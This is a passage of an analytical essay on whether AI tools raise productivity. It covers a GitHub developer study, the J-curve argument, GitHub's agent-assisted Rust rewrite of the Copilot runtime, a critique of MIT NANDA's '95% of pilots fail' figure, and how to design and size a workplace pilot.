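*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured the effect of AI at each stage of software development. It covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared each one with a similar developer who had been active a year earlier. The AI tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. Together they raised the number of commits (saved bundles of code changes) by 180%. The number of projects developers worked on rose by 50%,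 and the number of releases, or finished versions of a program, rose by only 30%.

Most of the gain disappeared between writing code and releasing it. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the work from the previous stage with human effort. Reviewing and testing are poor substitutes for code, and more code is a poor substitute for reviewing and testing. If human effort stays the same, the values they estimated from autocomplete imply roughly:

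**growth at a stage = (0.75 × *g*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)**

Here *g* is the growth at the previous stage, written as a multiple. Autocomplete raised the number of lines of code by 228%, so *g* is 3.28 and the next stage, the number of files changed, should grow 1.54 times. Applying the formula again gives each later stage:

| Stage | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, from the formula | Agents working alongside, measured |
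|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | (starting point) | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +54% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +30% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +19% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +13% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% | +20% |

Under this formula, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9%, because people still have to do everything that comes after the code is written. Demirer and colleagues call their model highly stylised, and they chose its values to fit these results, so the close match is not independent proof of the model.

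Agents exceeded the formula's predictions because they also do some of the later work, such as preparing pull requests. The bottleneck is therefore moving towards the end of the process as the tools improve. At the company that He and colleagues studied, it had reached the code reviewers.

The count of releases may understate the gain, because a team that publishes monthly makes 12 releases a year however much it puts into each one. Lines of code overstate it, because agents tend to write longer programs than necessary. The study also leaves out software that companies build for their own use, which is most of what a bank or an insurer writes. The 30% figure is good evidence that gains shrink between writing code and releasing it, but it doesn't reliably predict the gain at any particular company.

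Customers can also limit the gains, because they may not use the extra output. The number of new apps in Apple's store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 a month by April 2026. Yet Demirer and colleagues found no increase in the total use of each month's new apps during their first three months. Some of the new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find the good ones.

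### What has to change around the model

A language model lacks much of what employees know. A claims handler may know that a certain builder always overcharges, that last month's email replaced a rule in the manual, or that a customer who says "don't worry about it" needs a phone call. Retrieval, which looks up company documents for the model, can supply this knowledge only if somebody has written it down and kept it up to date.

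For *Context Collapse* (2026), Moss, Watkins and colleagues interviewed 15 professionals who often use generative AI, among them an accountant, a radiologist and a legal manager. They found two recurring problems. One is that stored information goes out of date. After a biologist told a chatbot that a technique suited one experiment, it kept recommending that technique when asked for new ideas. The other is that information from different situations gets mixed up. The radiologist asked about a middle-aged man and got suggestions that applied to children.

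The professionals dealt with this by keeping a separate conversation for each client or using different tools for different jobs. That takes time and doesn't help colleagues. Fifteen interviews can't show how common these problems are, and newer models may handle some of them better. But even a better model won't have access to a decision that a manager only announced in the corridor. A company can reduce the problem by giving each document an owner and an expiry date, and recording the reasons for exceptions.

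Employers' policies also make a large difference to how much people use the tools. Humlum and Vestergaard compared Danish workers in the same occupations:

| What the employer does | Have used a chatbot at work | Use one daily |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% | 7% |
| Encourages use | 76% | 18% |
| Encourages use, provides a company chatbot and trains staff | 93% | 28% |

The comparison is not an experiment, and enthusiastic staff may persuade their employer to adopt such policies. But the pattern held when the researchers adjusted for workers' tasks and for firms' size, age and productivity. Workers who received training without encouragement reported smaller benefits, perhaps because some courses mainly teach people what not to do.

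Yet even the workplaces that did all three showed no change in pay or employment. Encouragement and training get more people to use the tool, but they don't remove a bottleneck elsewhere in the process. To do that, the company has to redesign the work. The insurer in the earlier example could let handlers approve small claims themselves, so that fewer files wait for a manager. It could also have the model check for missing documents when the customer first reports the loss, instead of a week later.

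Somebody also has to be responsible for the result. If the IT department buys the summariser, the claims department uses it and the finance department expects the saving, each can do its part well without anyone deciding how the handlers should use the time they save. A manager who is responsible for the cost and duration of the whole process has a reason to make that decision. Many companies seem not to have got this far. *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026) reports executives as saying that most companies had given workers access to AI but had not worked out what to do next.

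Redesign also creates work. In the Danish workplaces with active policies, more than one chatbot user in six had taken on entirely new tasks because of AI. Across all workplaces, about a quarter of the new AI-related tasks involved fitting the tools into existing work, for example by writing rules for their use. Another 35% involved reviewing what the models produced or making sure it met ethical and legal requirements. Some of this work is temporary, but checking may be needed for as long as the models make mistakes.

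### The J-curve argument

The time that companies spend on redesign could put them in the early dip of a J-curve. The argument has five premises:

1. Some technologies are useful in almost every kind of work, but pay off fully only after firms reorganise around them.
2. Reorganising uses staff time now, and accounts mostly record that time as a cost, although it creates something of lasting value.
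3. Measured productivity therefore stalls or falls while firms reorganise.
4. Afterwards, firms produce more with the same staff, and measured productivity rises above its old level.
5. Language models are such a technology, and firms are now reorganising around them.

A hypothetical firm has 100 employees who each produce one unit a year. For two years, five of them redesign the firm's processes instead. Output falls to 95 units a year, so measured productivity is 5% lower. In the third year all 100 return to production and make 1.1 units each, or 110 in total. The ten extra units make up for the ten lost over the previous two years. Judged on output after 18 months, the project would have looked like a failure.

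Electricity is the classic example. In the usual account, factory owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and left everything else as it was. Machines still stood close to the central shaft that drove them, and the gains were modest. Decades later, engineers gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange the factory in the order of the work. Productivity then rose much faster.

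Computers followed a similar course. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American productivity growth picked up in the second half of the 1990s, after firms had spent years buying computers and learning to use them. Fortune (2026) describes research from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that compares companies' spending on AI today with the early years of the internet.

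These precedents support the first four premises, but people remember them because the technologies succeeded. A technology that never pays off also begins with costs and disappointing results, so an early dip doesn't show whether a technology will eventually succeed.

Language models also differ from computers in how companies pay for them. In the 1990s, firms bought much of the equipment, and this investment accounted for roughly half of the productivity gain. Baslandze and colleagues estimate that extra capital per worker accounts for only about 15% of the expected gain from AI at the firms they surveyed, because most firms rent the technology. *AI, productivity, and work*, a shorter article about their survey, compares this to renting capital from the technology companies that build the data centres.

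Renting AI makes it easier to start, so the benefits could arrive sooner than they did with computers. But it also makes it easy to adopt AI without changing anything else. A firm that spends $258 per employee, mostly on subscriptions and other services, may not be reorganising at all. That figure leaves out managers' time, so the firm could be doing more than its spending suggests. Still, premise 5 is the weakest part of the argument. Companies that only buy licences are not in the early dip of a J-curve, so waiting will not bring them the later gains.

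There is also little direct evidence of a dip, since the lower profit margins in the study of S&P 500 companies may only reflect changes across whole industries. The new tasks in Danish workplaces are a better sign that some employers are spending time on reorganisation, though employment and pay did not fall in these workplaces either.

### Three rival explanations

Without a date for the upturn, the J-curve can explain any disappointing result as part of the dip. It is more useful to compare its predictions with those of other explanations:

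| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| J-curve | Firms that reorganise do worse at first and later clearly better than firms that don't |
| The gains are small | Results stay modest, even at firms that finished reorganising years ago |
| The gains are poorly measured | Customers get better or faster service, but revenue per employee hardly changes |
| The gains are recent | Results improve first where the newest tools spread first, with no dip beforehand |

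Executives themselves forecast only small gains, with productivity rising 1.4% over three years, or less than half a percent a year. The March version of the study by Baslandze and colleagues cites a lower estimate by Daron Acemoglu, that AI will raise total factor productivity (output from given amounts of labour and capital) by at most 0.66% over ten years. It also cites a higher estimate by Aghion and Bunel, who reason from earlier technological revolutions and arrive at 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year. The two cited estimates differ by a factor of more than ten, mainly because they start from different evidence.

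The argument that gains are small is strongest for chat assistants, which save minutes on tasks that take up a limited part of the day. It is weaker for programming, where gains have grown with each generation of tools.

Poor measurement hides some benefits. If a customer hears about a claim in a day instead of a week, the insurer's revenue may not change. Competition can also hide gains. If every insurer cuts the cost of handling claims by 2%, they may all lower their premiums, and the benefit goes to customers rather than to insurers' profits. The gap that Baslandze and colleagues found between output per worker and revenue per worker fits this explanation. But it could also mean that people overestimated the gains, as programmers did in METR's first trial when they believed that AI had made them faster even though it had slowed them down. And poor measurement can't explain why companies'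 wage bills have not changed, because payroll records are accurate.

The timing of the evidence supports the view that the gains are recent. The Danish records end in 2024, and both surveys of executives ended by January 2026. Demirer and colleagues found that the extra output of developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release levelled off while Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were Anthropic's best models, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 appeared in late 2025. Better models seem to have caused this rise, since the developers had already had months to learn the tool. The rise came too late to show much in company results for 2025.

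National statistics could help decide between the explanations, but economists disagree about what they show. Erik Brynjolfsson, who helped develop the J-curve theory, estimates that American productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its average over the past decade, and believes that the upturn has begun. The Decoder notes that the data are noisy, that spending on data centres may have caused much of the economic growth, and that Brynjolfsson co-founded an AI consulting firm. In March, Imas's regularly updated review, *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, also concluded that revised figures showed signs of gains from AI.

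Others are not convinced. Fortune (2026) reports that Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, wrote in February that there might be a J-curve for AI, then added "Maybe not", and that productivity growth then slowed in the first quarter. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve Board did most of the analysis for *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* in June. They concluded that AI's effect on national productivity was still small and that the recent improvement probably had causes that predate generative AI.

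A rough calculation supports them. Productivity growth in 2025 was about 1.3 percentage points above its ten-year average. If AI added 0.6%, as the American executives' answers on revenue and employment imply, it would account for a little under half of that difference. The four-country average of 0.29% over three years is about 0.1% a year, which would account for less than a tenth. Neither survey is designed to cover the companies that build AI, so the true contribution could be larger, but AI use at ordinary firms probably doesn't explain most of the improvement.

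Reports from companies later in 2026 are mixed. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that firms increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, although the effects are not clear in national data. These firms have an incentive to tell investors that AI is helping. In October, Moore's *Top economist warns AI is giving ‘zero financial payoff’ to many firms* (2026) reported a complaint that only technology companies were benefiting so far. That would fit both the recent spread of coding agents, which help software firms most, and a J-curve in which those firms reorganised first.

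The best explanation seems to be that the gains from chat assistants are small and the gains in programming are recent. The J-curve remains plausible for companies that are redesigning their work, but nobody has yet shown the upturn in ordinary firms' results. One early check is the financial executives' forecast that AI would raise productivity, measured by revenue and employment, by 1.8% in 2026. If they report something close to that in early 2027, the case for a delay will look much stronger. If they report another 0.6% and again expect the larger gain a year later, small gains will be the more likely explanation.

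## How to test a claim of success or failure

Managers usually hear about language models through single numbers, such as the hours a tool saved or the share of pilots that failed. Ten questions help them judge such a number, whether it is good news or bad.

### Ten questions

| Question | What can go wrong without an answer | Usual direction of the error |
|---|---|---|
| What task did the model do? | Readers apply a result from an easy task to harder ones | Too favourable |
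| What outcome counted as success? | Almost any tool passes a low bar, such as "staff like it", and useful tools fail a high one, such as extra profit within months | Either |
| Compared with what? | The model gets the credit for everything else that changed | Too favourable if results were already improving |
| Over what period? | A short trial misses gains that take practice, and faults that appear later | Either |
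| At what full cost? | The token bill stands in for the whole cost | Too favourable |
| With what error rate? | Nobody subtracts repairs, or the harm from errors that got through | Too favourable |
| In how many attempts? | The case may be the best of many, or the worst | Whichever way the publisher prefers |
| Who reported it? | Vendors gain from successes, and people who sell remedies gain from failures | Towards the reporter's interest |
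| With which model? | Readers apply an old result to better models | Too unfavourable |
| Did use continue? | A tool that staff later dropped still counts as a success | Too favourable |

Most of these gaps make a success look bigger than it was. When a claim of failure is wrong, the cause is more often a strict definition of success, a short measurement period or an old model.

A reader can often fill a gap in a claim with a pessimistic guess. If a tool saves $1 million a year and the company reports only $50,000 in token costs, the other costs would have to reach $950,000 to cancel the saving. Guessing doesn't work when the comparison is missing, because then nobody knows whether the $1 million is right.

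### GitHub's rewrite of its Copilot software

The agents in GitHub's Copilot depend on a program called the runtime, which manages their sessions, tools and calls to the model. In 2026 GitHub translated the runtime from the programming language TypeScript into Rust, partly so that software written in six languages could run it directly. Stephen Toub, an engineer at GitHub's owner, Microsoft, led the work, and agents wrote most of the code. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026), Toub says that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) treats the project as a sign that the economics of software have changed.

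The published figures have quite different foundations:

| Figure | Basis |
|---|---|
| More than 800,000 lines of Rust in production | GitHub's count |
| About 14.5 weeks, 128 pull requests and 135 releases | GitHub's records |
| 3 to 6 times faster as a separate process, and 6 to 21 times faster inside another program | GitHub's own benchmarks |
| About $120,000 in tokens and three weeks of Toub's time | Toub's accounting |
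| "A year or two" for a whole team without agents | Toub's estimate of something that never happened |

GitHub promoted the project as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) calls this true in a narrow sense. Toub's teammates reviewed the work and built the links to other programming languages, and customers still have to turn on the fastest mode themselves.

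The $120,000 and the three weeks leave out several costs:

- the teammates' time
- the computing needed to run the tests
- the effort of keeping old and new parts working together during the move
- any training that colleagues needed in Rust
- repairs and maintenance since the rewrite

The original program and its tests also cost money, and without them the agents would not have known what to build.

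These omissions probably don't overturn the claim that the rewrite was cheap. If an engineer costs $300,000 a year, Toub's three weeks cost about $17,000. An engineer that senior costs more, but not enough to matter here. If ten teammates each spent a fifth of their time on the project for 14.5 weeks, they would add about $167,000, bringing the total to roughly $305,000. Even four engineers working for a year would cost $1.2 million, about four times as much.

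The weaker part is the estimate of a year or two, because nobody did the work both ways. An older project gives a rough check. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* describes how Sentry, a software company, converted 95,000 lines from JavaScript to TypeScript in 2021. About ten engineers worked on it over a year and a half, at an estimated cost of $2 million to $4 million. GitHub ended up with more than eight times as many lines, in a language much further from the original, so Toub's estimate isn't excessive, although line count is a poor measure of work.

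GitHub's return also depends on what it would have done without agents. If a rewrite was unaffordable, GitHub would probably have kept the old runtime. In that case it did not save a team's wages for a year or two, since it would never have spent them. It gained a faster runtime that other programs can use more easily, and the value of that depends on customers. The usual comparison of $120,000 with a team's salary therefore doesn't measure GitHub's return. It is more useful to a company that has to replace an old system whatever the cost.

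GitHub also avoided stopping other development, a common problem with rewrites. *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026) quotes Toub as saying that the rest of the team greatly expanded the runtime during the rewrite. Toub replaced one component at a time, so customers kept receiving new versions.

The headline figures don't include an error rate. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) mentions automated testing and human review, but according to Jovanović no human read all 800,000 lines. It would be useful to compare the number of faults that reached customers in the six months before and after the move, but Toub published the account in September 2026, too early to make that comparison.

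The task also suited agents unusually well. Engineer's Codex explains that in a rewrite the existing program acts as the specification, so agents can check their work against it, although they tend to miss behaviour that nobody wrote down. Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, also had something to check against. Willison (2026) relays its developers' explanation that their tests were in TypeScript and so still worked after the rest of the program had moved to Rust. New software and claims letters have no such reference.

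Engineer's Codex lists similar projects at Shopify, X and Discord, but no abandoned rewrites. Microsoft sells Copilot, so it had a reason to publish this example. Copilot also offers models from several vendors, so another company would need to know which ones the project used before budgeting for a repeat. The project is strong evidence that a skilled engineer with agents and a supporting team can translate a large, well-tested program within months, but the success rate of such attempts is unknown.

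### The report behind the 95% figure

The best-known claim of failure comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025). The researchers belong to Project NANDA, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that develops infrastructure for AI agents. Between January and June 2025 they interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. They described their findings as preliminary.

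The 95% is what remains after a 5% success rate for tools built or adapted for a particular task, as opposed to general assistants such as ChatGPT. Of the organisations, 60% had evaluated such tools, 20% had piloted one and 5% had implemented one successfully. If each group is part of the one before, 100 organisations divide as follows:

| Organisations | How far they got with task-specific tools |
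|---|---|
| 40 | Never evaluated one |
| 40 | Evaluated one but ran no pilot |
| 15 | Ran a pilot but had not reached success |
| 5 | Succeeded |

Of the 95 "failures", 80 had never run a pilot. Five of the 20 organisations that had run one succeeded, a success rate of 25%. For general assistants, 50% of organisations had run a pilot and 40% had implemented an assistant, a rate of 80%.

Even the 25% is very uncertain. Challapally and colleagues say that sample sizes varied and that the figures came from individual interviews, not company records. If all 52 organisations answered, about ten had run a pilot and about three had succeeded. With numbers that small, the true success rate could plausibly be from 7% to 65%.

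The definition of success changes within the report. Beside the chart, a task-specific tool succeeds if users or executives have reported a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit. In the appendix, success means deployment beyond the pilot with measurable indicators, and the researchers measured the return six months after the pilot. The summary goes further and states that 95% of organisations are getting "zero return". The interviewers asked executives whether they had seen a measurable return from any deployment, but the report doesn't give a count of the answers. An organisation could also save a great deal of time with ChatGPT and still be counted in the 95%, because ChatGPT isn't a task-specific tool.

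The time limit probably makes the results look worse. Research ended in June 2025, so a pilot had to finish by December 2024 to have a six-month result, and its tools ran on 2024 models. Challapally and colleagues also found that large companies took nine months or longer to get from a pilot to full implementation, so many would not have finished when results were measured. They acknowledge that six months may be too short and understate success.

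### The authors' case and the critics'

Challapally and colleagues mainly argue that custom tools fail because they don't fit the work or learn from corrections, and that buyers who insist on both do better. They don't argue that language models are useless. They found that employees at more than 90% of the companies they surveyed regularly used personal AI tools for work, while only 40% of companies had bought an official subscription. One lawyer's firm had spent $50,000 on a contract analysis tool, but the lawyer preferred to draft with ChatGPT because its answers were better and easier to adjust. The report also describes companies that saved $2 million to $10 million a year by ending outsourcing contracts.

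That argument is plausible, and abandoned pilots are common. In S&P Global's survey, the average organisation dropped 46% of its proofs of concept. The report also acknowledges many of its limits. It calls the adoption figures "directionally accurate" and warns that organisations willing to be interviewed may differ from the rest.

In *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, Raynovich (2025) calls the MIT NANDA report clickbait with obvious flaws in its data, and complains that readers had to fill in a form to get it. In *The MIT '95% of AI Pilots Fail' Statistic Doesn't Hold Up*, Zava (2026) tried to reconstruct the 95% figure and couldn't. Zava's objection is more useful because anyone with the report can check it.

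Other numbers in the report are inconsistent too. It counts eight industries in one place and nine in another, and gives sales and marketing 50% of AI budgets in one sentence and about 70% in another. The budgets are hypothetical, since executives were dividing an imaginary $100. More seriously, the text says that tools bought from outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time and tools built internally about 33%. Any mixture of the two would put the overall rate at 33% or more, which is hard to reconcile with a 95% failure rate. The accompanying table labels nearly the same figures as shares of all deployments, which would not show how often either kind of tool reached deployment.

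NANDA also has a stake in the diagnosis. Its report lists NANDA's own framework among the technologies that will help companies succeed, and warns that the time to act is running out. This is a reason to be wary of the conclusion that agents with memory are what's missing, though it doesn't make the interviews false.

### How the figure changed as it spread

The claim first changed within the report itself, from 5% of organisations to "5% of custom enterprise AI tools" and then to 5% of pilots "extracting millions in value". On August 18, 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that about 5% of pilot programmes achieved rapid revenue acceleration, a much stricter test than a remark about productivity. It also gave the sample as 150 interviews and 350 surveyed employees, but neither number matches the report. The next day, a second article in Fortune (2025) said that 95% of organisations reported zero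 impact on profit and loss. Ramel (2025), published the same day as the second article, gave the sample correctly, so the right numbers were available from the start.

Within a week the unit being counted had changed again. Redmond Channel Partner's *MIT Finds Only 1 in 20 AI Investments Translate into ROI* (2025) counts investments in its headline and businesses in its text. One company can make many investments, so the two rates could be very different. The essay *How “95%” escaped into the world* attributes the number's spread partly to borrowed authority, because people presented it as MIT research, rarely with a footnote.

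Academic work has also repeated the claim. Casoria and colleagues cite MIT research for the statement that 95% of generative AI implementations fail. By October 2026, Blake's *AI Agent Pilots Fail on Data Integration* had attributed the failures mainly to poor integration and inconsistent data. The MIT report does say that tools integrate badly with the way people work, but it identifies organisational design as the dominant barrier, "not integration or budget".

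The interviews support the much smaller claim that, in early 2025, few of the organisations NANDA spoke to had a task-specific tool they considered a clear success, and most had never piloted one. This is weak evidence of how likely a company is to succeed if it starts a pilot with the models of late 2026.

### A pilot that could settle the matter

A company can't learn its own return from the GitHub or NANDA studies, but it can run a pilot to answer most of the ten questions. An insurer testing a claims summariser, for example, should first work out the smallest gain worth paying for. In the earlier example, the summaries cost $110,000 a year and handlers' time cost $1.04 million, so the summaries had to save about 11% of that time to break even. A pilot that can't detect gains below 30% would be little use, because it could miss a gain large enough to justify the cost.

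The insurer then chooses at random which handlers get the tool. If managers have promised it to everyone, they can randomise the order in which handlers get it instead. Handlers who share files should be in the same group, because otherwise the comparison group benefits from the summaries too. The analysis should keep all handlers in their assigned group, including those who never open the tool, since the insurer would pay for them as well.

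Before the pilot starts, the insurer writes down one main outcome, such as correctly settled claims per paid hour, and a few warning signs, such as complaints and reopened claims. Choosing the outcome afterwards would make it easy to mistake chance for success. If a tool has no effect on 20 unrelated measures, there is still a 64% chance that at least one will look statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

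Time spent checking summaries is the easiest to overlook. The claims system can log when a handler opens the summary, goes back to the original file and corrects something. It should also log the time that managers and colleagues spend dealing with mistakes.

To compare quality, experienced reviewers grade a random sample of finished claims from both groups without knowing which ones involved the model. Somebody has to remove signs of the tool first, such as its standard headings. The insurer should record serious errors separately.

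The finance department adds up every cost, including integration, training, reviews and the hours spent running the pilot, and separates one-off costs from recurring ones. The project team keeps the same version of the model throughout, or at least notes the date of each change. A check six months after the pilot shows whether handlers still use the tool.

Finally, the insurer should set an end date in advance and judge the main outcome only once, at the end. If the tool makes no difference, a manager who checks the results ten times and stops at the first significant difference has about a 19% chance of wrongly concluding that it helps or harms, instead of 5%. The insurer can still agree beforehand to switch the tool off immediately if it causes serious harm, such as a summary that leads to a wrongful refusal. It should also agree how to interpret an unclear result, which doesn't show that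 the tool failed.

### Why 20 people can miss a 10% gain

Say the average handler settles 20 claims a day, and the tool really raises this by 10%, to 22. Handlers differ, with a standard deviation of four claims a day. The insurer gives the tool to ten handlers and compares them with ten others. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the difference between the two groups, is:

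**4 × √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 1.8 claims a day**

The true gain of two claims is barely larger than that. With so few people, the measured difference would have to be at least about 3.8 claims, or 19%, to be statistically significant. The pilot has only a 19% chance of finding a gain that large, and about a 13% chance of showing that the handlers with the tool did worse. If it finds a significant gain, the measured gain will be at least about 1.9 times the true one. A small pilot can therefore make the same tool look like a failure or exaggerate its benefit.

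More handlers would help, and so would records of what each handler did before the pilot. If earlier output has a correlation of 0.8 with later output, adjusting for it removes 64% of the variance between handlers:

| Handlers in the pilot | Chance of detecting the gain | Chance if the insurer adjusts for earlier output |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19% | 42% |
| 48 | 40% | 81% |
| 128 | 80% | Over 99% |

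An insurer with only 20 handlers can assign claims at random instead of people. In 20 working days they settle about 8,000 claims, and the system could attach a summary to half of them. Each claim takes 24 minutes on average. Even if the standard deviation is also 24 minutes, the standard error of the difference is about half a minute:

**24 × √(1/4,000 + 1/4,000) ≈ 0.54 minutes**

A 10% gain in output would mean spending about 2.2 minutes less on each claim. That is four times the standard error, so the pilot would almost certainly detect it. This design measures only the time spent on each claim, so the insurer would still have to find out whether handlers use the minutes they save to settle more claims.
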